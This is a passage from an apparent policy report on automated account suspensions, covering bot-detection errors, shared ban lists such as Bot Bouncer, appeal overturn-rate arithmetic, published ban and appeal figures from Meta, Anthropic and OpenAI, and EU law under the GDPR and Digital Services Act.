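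The users who wrote to The Verge thought that the bans had mainly affected trans women. Ngak replied that there was "no evidence that trans users were disproportionately among" the affected accounts. Neither side published a count. The people who contacted a journalist are not a random sample of those banned, but Tumblr probably has no reliable record of who is trans, so a lack of evidence is weak reassurance. The company also had a reason to check before it switched the system on, because in 2022 it had settled discrimination allegations with New York City's human rights commission over a 2018 adult content ban that reportedly affected LGBTQ+ material most. The settlement required a review of its moderation algorithms.

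A platform can test for this without asking users about their identity. It can compare how often a new rule would flag people who post under particular tags with how often it would flag everyone else. Moderators can then read a sample wherever the rate is unusually high.

### One classification, many bans

Discord and Tumblr each controlled both the flag and the ban. On Reddit, volunteers run the communities, called subreddits, and many subreddits share tools that pass a classification from one to another.

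Bot Bouncer is an app that bans bots from the subreddits that install it. A moderator reports a suspicious account to a central subreddit, r/BotBouncer, with an explanation if the evidence isn't obvious. The account then goes through what the documentation calls "a mix of automated and human classification". A 2026 update reworded the reporting form to make clear that these reports are reviewed manually. The same update made the app's detection code run in every subreddit that has it installed. Moderators who use the app in banning mode may therefore be accepting some bans that no person has decided on.

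Suppose that Marta also uses Reddit, that twelve football subreddits she likes use Bot Bouncer, and that she has posted in three of them this week. If Bot Bouncer classifies her as a bot, it soon bans her from those three, because it looks back over the past week. It bans her from each of the other nine when she next posts there. One mistake can lead to twelve bans, and a moderator who looks through her history may think that twelve communities each decided to ban her.

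A moderator who unbans Marta corrects the mistake only in their own subreddit. The app adds her to that subreddit's list of exempt accounts and by default won't ban her there again. But she is still classified as a bot, so the other eleven bans remain in place or are still to come. To undo them, she or a moderator has to write to r/BotBouncer. If that appeal succeeds, the app lifts its bans automatically.

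Bot Bouncer exempts a subreddit's moderators and approved users from bans by default, and it leaves alone service bots that act only when a user calls them. Moderators can also have the app report or hold back suspicious posts instead of banning anyone, which the documentation recommends as a way to gauge its accuracy. However, because of a current fault in Reddit's developer platform, moderators can see that Bot Bouncer held a post but not why.

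Corrections can also fail to take effect. One Bot Bouncer update fixed a fault that had stopped classification changes from working on some subreddits after 15 April 2026. During such a fault, a subreddit can keep treating someone as a bot after the central reviewers have cleared them, much as at Discord.

The app's predecessor, BotDefense, had a similar problem when it closed. By 2023, it covered 3,650 subreddits and listed 144,926 accounts. Its volunteers quit that summer over Reddit's new terms for developers, but promised to keep handling appeals for at least 90 days. They asked subreddits to keep the tool installed until 3 October so that it could still lift bans. Subreddits that removed it sooner would have kept bans that the tool could no longer undo. A shared list needs a plan for closing, and the simplest is to have every ban expire unless it is renewed.

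BotDefense added 10,070 accounts to its ban list in January 2023 and 5,517 in May, and it typically reversed about four bans a month. That is less than 0.1% of the accounts added in either month, but the reversals include only people who noticed the ban, found the right address and convinced the volunteers who had banned them.

Shared lists save a lot of work, and a small subreddit may have nobody who can recognise a bot, so the remedy is to keep the lists and share the evidence along with each classification. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), moderators of independent social media servers, who share lists of other servers to block, asked for something similar. They wanted a public list of suspects on which moderators could comment and vote, a shared library of evidence, and scorecards showing how strict each list is. If the only evidence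 in Marta's entry were "200 reposts a day", a football moderator could see at once that it was weak.

Mistakes spread differently with AutoModerator, Reddit's own moderation bot, because each subreddit writes its own rules for it. A bad rule affects only that subreddit, though a fault in the shared software could affect them all. Sun and colleagues found that AutoModerator is now about ten times as active on Reddit as all the other bots in their data combined.

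### When nobody has reviewed the account yet

Every system that waits for a reviewer needs a rule for what happens when the review is late. Suppose a platform makes flagged accounts read-only until a moderator reviews them. It flags 1,000 accounts a day, its moderators can review 800, and 52% of flags are wrong, as in the earlier example. After 30 days, 6,000 accounts are waiting, over 3,100 of them belong to people, and a newly flagged account will wait more than a week. Nobody decided to restrict these people for that long; it happened because the platform has too few moderators and the restriction has no end date.

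If the restriction lapses after two days instead, the backlog stops growing, but about 200 accounts a day regain full access without review, including about 96 bots. Letting restrictions lapse is still usually the better default for suspected bots, because the other 104 accounts belong to people. A bot operator could exploit this by creating thousands of obvious fakes to clog the queue until the restrictions on his better accounts lapse. The platform can make that less profitable by limiting returning read-only accounts to 20 posts a day until someone reviews them.

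The opposite default, in which the account stays restricted until a person clears it, suits flags for child abuse images or a hijacked account. The platform then has to have enough reviewers to keep up with the queue, and someone should get an alert when the oldest case has waited longer than a set limit.

The software should also reject a request to suspend an account unless the request includes either a named reviewer's verdict or an automatic rule that someone has approved for that kind of account. A pause on uploads wouldn't need either. With this check, a bug that turned a pause into a ban would have produced an error message instead of locking out the user. Discord hasn't published the details of its bug, so it may have had a similar check that failed.

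### Does clearing an account restore everything?

A moderator's decision often reaches the platform as a message from one program to another. One example is Coop, an open-source moderation console whose documentation ROOST publishes. A platform sends Coop an appeal with an identification number, and Coop sends the number back once a moderator has reviewed the case. If the appeal succeeds, the platform's own software still has to restore the account. If that software loses the message, the user stays banned even though the case looks finished to the moderator.

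A suspension can also trigger other penalties. Sportskeeda describes an earlier error in Discord's spam filter, which terminated accounts and also banned their internet addresses. If Discord had restored only the accounts, the address bans could still have locked out their owners at home, along with anyone who shared the connection. The freeze on Ed Andersen's Google Payments account had similar secondary effects.

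The platform should therefore record each consequence with the flag that caused it, including hidden posts, lost group memberships, blocked addresses and frozen payments, so that clearing the flag can reverse them all. Clearing the flag should also correct the detector's training data.

On Tildes, donn pointed out that if a law required automatic police reports for every match, people would have been reported for pictures of grids. A platform can quickly restore an account, but it can't remove a name from police records, so it should never send such a report before a person has confirmed the match. It can at least compensate users for lost time. After an earlier wave of false child-safety bans, Discord gave the affected users three months of its paid service, according to TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*.

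### Who can raise the number of suspensions?

Software takes most moderation actions in some online communities, so a small change to it can affect more actions than the human moderators take in total. In a sample of Reddit communities, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) counted 39 bots among 967 moderator accounts, and the bots took 73% of the 25,812 daily actions. That is about 480 actions a day for each bot and between seven and eight for each person.

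A daily limit on automatic suspensions protects against a sudden jump, whether or not someone has lowered the threshold. If a detector normally suspends 1,000 accounts a day, the platform could stop it at 1,500 and send the remaining flags to moderators. Many platforms would probably also want a second person to approve a lower threshold, but that alone isn't enough, because suspensions can jump without a change in the threshold. This can happen when a new version of the detector scores accounts differently, as was probably the case with Botometer.

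Reddit's software once banned more than 90 communities that allowed adult content, as 9to5Mac's *Reddit banned 90+ subreddits ‘accidentally’ but some are worried* reported. The stated reason was that they had no moderators, but all of them did. Reddit restored the communities and blamed a bug. If the software had been limited to five bans before a person checked them, that person could have looked at the moderator lists and prevented the other 85 or more bans.

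Real attacks also push the numbers up, and a limit of 1,500 would have been useless to Digg in its first hours. The engineer on duty needs to be able to raise the limit quickly, but only for a few hours and for a narrow group, such as accounts less than a day old. People with new accounts lose little if they are suspended, and an attacker who has to use old accounts will run out of them sooner.

### Which alarm would have caught the Discord bug?

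An alarm on Discord's total number of bans might never have gone off. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts a day, and the number typically varies by 500 from day to day. If the 8,200 bans were spread evenly from 1 May to 3 July, they came to about 130 a day, too few to stand out. But if bans for one reason usually number 20 a day, a rise to 150 would be obvious. Platforms should watch each detector and each reason separately. They should also track the age of suspended accounts, because a spam filter that suddenly suspends ten-year-old accounts has probably gone wrong.

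Even an alarm of that kind can miss a fault that has lasted long enough to look normal. The July weekend that PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* called a spike had 200 bans in two days, or 100 a day, which is below the earlier average. The weekend probably drew attention because the pictures were so plainly innocent and so alike that users could see they had the same problem. People banned in May over assorted harmless images had no easy way to find one another.

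A better check compares the accounts that staff had cleared with the accounts still banned for the same flag. Discord must have had both lists in some form, and no account should be on both for more than a few minutes. This check doesn't require knowing the normal number of bans, and it would have worked in May, as soon as staff cleared the first account. Running it every hour would be an easy first step toward the "better safeguards so this can't quietly happen again" that Discord promised but didn't describe.

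### Starting slowly and stopping quickly

A platform can first run a new rule without affecting anyone. It records which accounts the rule would have suspended, and moderators check a random sample. If they check 300 and find no human users, humans probably make up less than 1% of the recorded accounts. The rule can then send flags to moderators, as Bot Bouncer's reporting mode does. Automatic suspension comes last and begins with a small random share of accounts, because testing only in one country or on the company's own staff could miss mistakes that affect people with other languages or habits.

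A trial run of the detector wouldn't have revealed Discord's bug, because the matches were only part of the problem. Testers also need to follow some cases from the flag to the final outcome. They can flag a few test accounts, have a reviewer clear them, and check whether each account can upload a picture again.

Each stage of a rollout has to last long enough for complaints to arrive and be read. The example detector would wrongly suspend 19,600 people if it were applied to all the accounts on a platform with a million. If the platform starts with 1% of accounts and doubles the share every day, the detector covers 64% by the seventh day and has wrongly suspended about 12,500 people. If appeals take a week to read, nobody has read the first one by then. Had the platform stayed at 1% for that week, it would have wrongly suspended 196 people.

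After engineers switch off a rule, suspensions already waiting in a queue may still go through, and those in force remain until somebody reverses them. Engineers should therefore practise the full shutdown on test accounts before they need it: stop new suspensions, cancel the ones still waiting, and restore every account the rule has suspended since a given time. Staff on duty at night and at weekends should be able to start the shutdown without asking permission, because an unnecessary one lets through only a few hours of extra spam, and flags will still reach the moderators in the meantime.

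## Do appeals undo wrongful suspensions?

When engineers find that a faulty rule has suspended people, they can restore all of those accounts at once. Anyone else who is wrongly suspended has to appeal. Appeals restore some accounts, but many wrongly suspended people never file one, and outside reviewers rarely see the evidence. Platforms often publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse, which readers can easily mistake for the share of all decisions that were wrong.

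### Overturn rates and error rates

Suppose a platform suspends 20,000 accounts as bots, and 1,000 of them belong to people, an error rate of 5%. If 30% of the wrongly suspended people appeal, and operators appeal for 2% of the 19,000 bots, the platform receives 300 valid appeals and 380 invalid ones. If 80% of the valid appeals succeed and all the invalid ones fail, the platform restores 240 accounts, and 760 people stay suspended. The overturn rate is 240 out of 680, or 35%, seven times the error rate.

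Write e for the error rate, a for the share of wrongly suspended people who appeal, g for the share of bots whose operators appeal, and c for the share of valid appeals that succeed. Then

overturn rate = (e × a × c) / (e × a + (1 − e) × g)

The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Overturn rate | People who stay suspended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 760 |
| 2,000 wrongful suspensions instead of 1,000 | 50% | 1,520 |
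| Only 10% of wrongly suspended people appeal | 17% | 920 |
| Only 20% of valid appeals succeed | 9% | 940 |
| Operators appeal for 10% of bots | 11% | 760 |

A platform that hides its appeal form or rejects nearly all appeals will have a lower overturn rate while more people stay suspended. A high overturn rate can mean that the detector is bad, that the appeal reviewers are good, or that few bot operators appeal.

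The number of reversals is more informative than the reversal rate because it gives a rough minimum for the number of mistakes. To estimate the total, a platform has to recheck a random sample of suspensions, including those nobody appealed. In this example, reviewers with good evidence would find about 50 people in a sample of 1,000 suspended accounts.

The example also suggests that platforms should be generous with appeals. If a wrongful suspension counts as 50 units of harm and a missed bot as 1, as before, this platform would do less harm by restoring every account that appealed. It would restore 60 more people, which prevents 3,000 units of harm, and 380 bots, which adds 380. Operators would soon notice and appeal for more of their bots, and the policy would stop reducing harm once they appealed for about 16% of them. But a platform can measure how many bots appeal, and it has little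 reason to demand strong proof from people until that number rises.

### The EU's reversal figures

The largest published numbers come from the European Union, where users have a legal right to appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. These figures cover all moderation, including deleted posts and hidden comments, so the rate for account suspensions alone could be much higher or lower.

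Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. His figures show that this reversal rate is not an error rate, though he calls it the closest thing available to a "self-graded error rate". YouTube reversed its decisions in 9.6% of complaints and the online retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. The people who complain to SHEIN are probably mostly merchants who know that their product is allowed and have the paperwork to show it, so its reversal rate is probably much higher than the share of all its removals that were wrong.

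Users in the EU who lose an internal appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Maynard says the data can't show whether these cases were unusually strong or whether platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Records from one dispute body suggest another explanation, that platforms often lose because they don't send the evidence.

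### Fewer than 150 decisions from 14,000 requests

Appeals Centre Europe is a dispute body that handles complaints, free of charge, about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads. It began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and these quickly became its most common type. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 describes their outcomes.

| Stage | Account suspensions |
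|---|---|
| Requests from users | More than 14,000 |
| Within the Centre's scope | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after the Centre had seen the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Overturned, as a share of those decided | 35% |

When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to the suspension. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may issue a default decision, which goes in the user's favour without anyone examining the case. Across all types of dispute, the Centre made 7,378 default decisions, or 72% of its total. Platforms lost 88% of cases including these defaults, close to Maynard's 85.5%, but 59% of the cases where the Centre saw the content.

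A default decision may do little for the user. The Centre's decisions aren't binding, although platforms must engage with them in good faith, and the Centre doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. The average decision took 65 days, so a user can wait two months, win, and still be locked out. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account disputes. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied the details that both sides agreed were enough, and sometimes they send only the user's profile text. In other cases they claim that suspensions for repeatedly sharing forbidden material fall outside the law, which the Centre says is wrong.

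In some cases, the platform may also have had no offending post to send when the Centre asked for one. Platforms had imposed most of the suspensions within the Centre's scope under their "account policies", which probably include rules on fake accounts. If Marta's network suspended her for reposting 200 times a day, no single post broke a rule. A reviewer would need the times of her posts, the apps that sent them and some of her login history. Platforms may not want to hand over data that could help bot operators avoid detection, but they could show it to a certified reviewer in confidence. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are now discussing common standards for these cases.

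The 35% comes from a small and possibly unusual group of cases. The Centre's figures by platform list 132 decisions, and it overturned the platform in 45 of them: 25 of 56 on Facebook, 6 of 20 on Instagram and 14 of 56 on TikTok. If platforms more readily sent content when the violation was plain, the share of unjustified suspensions among the other disputes could be higher. The Centre's decisions could lead to corrections. A Romanian user, for instance, appealed after TikTok suspended an account for hate speech. The Centre found that the post hadn't degraded anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out its decision.

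The Centre doesn't accept disputes over hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. The last exclusion is understandable, because the Centre would otherwise have to handle illegal images. But it also excludes people whom platforms have falsely accused of sharing such images, including many Meta users.

### Meta's wrongful bans

Meta has admitted individual mistakes but denied that they are widespread. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025), an AI-generated summary, reports that a malfunction in June 2025 suspended Facebook groups and accounts that had broken no rules. A second summary, OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), describes false accusations of child exploitation against thousands of users. Meta said there had been no increase in incorrect suspensions,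 according to a Guardian report that Slashdot quotes, but this is hard to assess without knowing how many there were before.

Several people got their accounts back only after a journalist asked about them. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, a user named Urbina says an appeal against a ban for child exploitation was rejected in less than a minute. Meta restored the account after the broadcaster contacted the company. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that included Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

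Journalists report the cases in which they helped, so these stories can't show how often ordinary appeals succeed. They do show that Meta rejected appeals from people whose accounts it later agreed to restore.

The cases continued as Meta moved more of the work to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed for at least 90% automation for some types of violation by the end of the year. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

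Meta says in its defence that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. It also told the New York Times that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those bans aren't evidence against the new tools, but the use of older tools doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

The 13% figure may combine wrongful penalties with missed violations, so we can't tell from it whether fewer innocent people lose their accounts either. Suppose human reviewers catch 2,000 violations, miss 800 and wrongly penalise 200 people. An AI system that catches 2,200, misses 600 and wrongly penalises 270 makes 13% fewer mistakes and catches 10% more violations, but it also penalises 35% more innocent people. Meta could address this objection by publishing separate figures for the two kinds of mistake.

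### Does a person read the appeal?

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks people still handle. Meta didn't answer when Stroebele Romero asked whether human review of an appeal was guaranteed (*Metas Willkür unterworfen*, "At the mercy of Meta's whims", 2026). Meta's statement could be true even if software rejects most appeals at an early stage and people decide only the few that go further. A person is unlikely to have read a case that was rejected in less than a minute. Meta could clear this up by publishing the share of account appeals that a person reads and how long that person typically spends on each.

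Some users don't get to argue their case. In May 2026, Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had suspended the Instagram accounts of his podcast and his equipment rental business because it had taken down the Facebook account linked to them. Meta's email gave no specific reason. He told Stroebele Romero that when he clicked the link to object, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any.

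Ann Austin, who runs the Hamburg arts platform PRAZZLE Arts, paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support staff. She reached a person once, but they couldn't help, and Meta permanently disabled the account after a few months. Meanwhile, festivals that had worked with her began to ask whether PRAZZLE Arts was stable, and some stopped replying.

Meta has tried to improve support with an AI assistant. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the assistant makes it easier for users to see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal. That would help people like Soza Martínez find the right form. But the assistant can only explain a suspension if Meta's systems have recorded a specific reason, and Marta would learn almost nothing from a reason such as "unusual activity".

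### A protest group mistaken for a bot

On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings coalition, an American protest movement, during a national day of demonstrations. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026), Meta said that a tool using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, triggered the suspension by reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account at about four times the normal rate. Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, said the requests "resembled automated bot traffic".

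If that is right, the software detected real automation but should not have suspended an account that people were running. Limiting how many pages the account could read per minute would have restricted the tool while letting the coalition keep posting.

That was Meta's second explanation. In the first, quoted in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026), Stone blamed frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The coalition replied that it had posted only a few times in the previous 24 hours. Legum asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted Meta about the group, and Meta didn't answer. The second explanation is more specific and doesn't conflict with the coalition's reply, but nobody outside Meta can check it. A user who had appealed on the basis of the first explanation would have argued about the wrong behaviour.

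Meta said an automated review found the mistake after about an hour. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes, and the coalition regained full access at 5:33 p.m., about four hours after the suspension. So an automated review can sometimes correct a mistaken automated suspension quickly, at least for an account this prominent. But the reversal still came too late for the coalition to reach its followers at the height of the protests.

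Meta has promised other important customers human review at a similar speed. In October, Brazil's electoral court demanded equal treatment for both presidential candidates. Meta then listed 17 measures, according to Wallace, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta couldn't do this for every suspended account, but it could extend the promise to others with a lot to lose, such as people who earn their living through the platform.

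### The Oversight Board's first case on a permanent ban

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (4 June 2026) is the Oversight Board's first decision on a permanent account ban. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions, usually on individual pieces of content, though it had earlier ruled on Meta's suspension of Donald Trump. Meta itself referred the case, which concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face.

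The Board upheld the ban and the removal of three other posts, calling the threats severe enough to justify permanently disabling the account. The central question was easy to decide, and the case had nothing to do with automation. Meta imposed the ban after employees the journalist knew passed on her complaints, so the case can't show how well Meta handles appeals from people its software has wrongly suspended.

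The public comments are more relevant. The Board received more than 750 that met its terms, mostly from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said they couldn't appeal, or that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. Some said they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, then lost those too because Meta forbids banned users from opening another. The commenters chose to write in and the Board didn't verify each story, but their complaints closely match the reported cases.

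In response, the Board set out principles for all social media companies:

- Companies should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is and how to appeal, and users should still be able to see this after losing access.
- Companies should disclose what part automation played in the review and the penalty.
- Users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal.
- Companies should give priority to human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

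The Board adds that an appeal isn't effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". If a detector suspended Marta because she reposts 200 times a day, it will give her a similar score on the same data. An appeal needs new evidence, such as a passkey check or her explanation, and a reviewer who can act on it.

The Board also criticises the lack of penalties between mild restrictions and a permanent ban. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and only stops them from broadcasting live for a time. The Board suggests a read-only period instead, which would also suit accounts suspected of being bots while their owners appeal.

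The weakest part is the list of data the Board wants companies to publish. It includes the number of disabled accounts, the rules involved and the number disabled after a government request, but not how many users appealed or how many got their accounts back, so outsiders can't calculate an overturn rate.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, though it expects to make them in later account cases. It still can't accept appeals from users who have lost their accounts. Board member Michael McConnell called the bans "not only inexplicable: unexplained", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

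Androguider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026) reports that Meta welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld its ban. Meta promised to review the Board's proposals and reply, within two months according to Poynter. It doesn't seem to have published a fuller reply since.

### What AI companies publish

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes the counts that the Board left off its list. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the second from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the third from the July edition of the same year.

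| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and the overturn rate more than tripled, while the share of bans that users appealed hardly changed. These totals fit several explanations. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, started to review appeals more carefully, or reversed one large batch of mistaken bans.

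The published counts also don't separate different kinds of ban. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and opening an account from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban, and none of these is the same as being a bot.

If every reversal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4% of its bans. If 30% of wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them succeeded, as in the earlier example, the total was 175,000 (1.5%), and 133,000 of those accounts are still banned. If only 10% appealed, with the same success rate, the total was 525,000 (4.6%). The published figures are consistent with all three error rates.

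People whose personal accounts Anthropic has banned for breaking its usage policy can still log in to export their data, which many of the Board's commenters couldn't do. The appeal form also requires a login, so banned users can appeal only because the ban still lets them log in.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. The main figures in its *Trust & transparency* count government requests for data and reports of child abuse material, but not bans, appeals or reversals. The company publishes data on complaints from EU users in separate spreadsheets. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company records warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against one piece of content. Dividing successful complaints by "suspensions" would therefore make wrongful suspensions look rarer than they are, since many of the users counted never lost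 access.

OpenAI's users have also reported wrongful suspensions that were upheld on appeal, which an overturn rate would not reveal. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complains that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation even though a bug had deactivated accounts. A reply confirms that a known fault had incorrectly deactivated some of them. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply about a "mass suspension event" in 2026 suggests that one user's appeal may have gone through before the wider fix.

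During such a fault, a reviewer may see only the faulty record and reject a valid appeal for what looks like a good reason. Once a platform finds the fault, it should reopen every appeal it rejected while the fault lasted, without waiting for people to file again, because many of them will have been told that the decision was final.

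## What does the law require before an account is suspended automatically?

The European Union regulates automatic account suspension far more strictly than the United States does, and two of its laws apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows platforms to moderate with software, but requires them to give reasons for suspensions, accept complaints and publish how often their systems make mistakes. The DSA doesn't replace the GDPR, so a platform with an excellent appeals process may still have broken the law by suspending someone automatically.

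### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated the article as a ban in principle. Such decisions are illegal unless an exception applies, even if the person never objects.

A suspension can meet the test by having either a legal effect or a similarly significant one. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, and a permanent suspension usually ends the user's contract with the platform. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and recruitment without human intervention. The translator who earns $2,000 a month through her account would lose something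 comparable. Marta's loss of a nine-day-old football account is a weaker case, unless a court accepts that ending her contract is enough.

The article has three exceptions. The first allows an automated decision that is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Platforms have a good argument that this covers newly registered accounts, because Facebook could hardly have offered a usable network while moderators reviewed 18 million fake accounts a day. The argument is much weaker for an account someone has used for ten years, because the platform could have set a challenge or waited for a moderator.

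The second exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises. The platform would have to name such a law, and its own terms of service don't count. The GDPR's preamble mentions laws against fraud and laws that keep a service secure and reliable, which might cover bot detection. The law must also contain safeguards, which according to the CJEU include suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. A platform that has never checked its detector's calibration, or its false positive rate among people who don't speak English, would have trouble showing that it meets these requirements.

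Explicit consent is the third exception, but clicking "I agree" under a long set of terms is unlikely to count as explicit consent to suspension by software. A platform that relies on consent or on the contract must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

Automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as political opinions, health or sexual orientation, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could be a problem for detectors that analyze posts, since an activist's posts reveal her politics. A detector that uses only login times and devices is less likely to have this problem.

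The GDPR protects people, not organisations, so a company with a suspended account would have to rely on the DSA or its contract with the platform.

### When the score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it made no decisions, because its customers decided whom to lend to.

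The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. On a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

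Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, points out that the result depends on this finding about how banks behaved. The same would be true of bot scores. Suppose a vendor sells scores to two social networks. One suspends 97 of every 100 accounts that score above 0.8, while moderators at the other clear half of the accounts in that range. The first network draws strongly on the score, so the vendor may be making automated decisions about its users. The vendor has a much better argument that it is not making such decisions at the second network, although it sells both the same product.

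Most large platforms run their own detectors and are responsible for both the score and the suspension, so the CJEU's concern about a gap between two companies doesn't arise. But a court would still have to ask whether the moderator made a decision or only passed on the detector's result.

A court could misjudge moderators' independence in either direction if it relied on how often they follow the score. A careful moderator confirms nearly every flag from a very precise detector, so she may look as if she approves flags without reviewing them. The score swayed the moderators in the earlier example, but they would confirm only 66% of their queue, far from "almost all cases", so they may look independent.

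A platform needs better evidence that its moderators decide for themselves, such as their results on planted test accounts or records of the verdicts they reached before seeing the bot-detection score.

### Symbolic review at Uber

European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review", as Rijo notes. A manager who approves the suspension threshold almost certainly doesn't meet that standard, because she never considers any particular account.

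In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the standard to drivers whom Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its software only produced signals, which specialist staff examined before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had or shown that they had really influenced the outcome. On the evidence it had, the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

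The judgment matters for bot detection because Uber's process was very similar, with software flagging suspicious behaviour and an employee confirming it. A platform in Uber's position has to show the court what the reviewer saw, how long she had and whether she could overrule the software. Saying that a person reviews every flag isn't enough. The platform would struggle to show real review if its moderators got ten seconds per account and had to justify every account they cleared but none that they suspended.

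Uber's deactivations also led to a fine of €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes it as the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. The Dutch regulator announced the fine on 21 August 2026, after 171 French drivers complained about Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation.

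News reports differ on how much human review there was. Xinhua writes that Uber failed to provide adequate review, while Rijo (2026) writes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that there was none. Uber has appealed, so the fine isn't final. The drivers depended on their accounts for income, and a regulator might be more lenient about accounts that people use only for fun.

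### A hidden restriction on X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, discovered in October 2023 that his account on X no longer appeared in search suggestions. He had shared a post criticising an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material, and X's software had apparently misclassified the post as related to abuse. X hadn't told him about the restriction.

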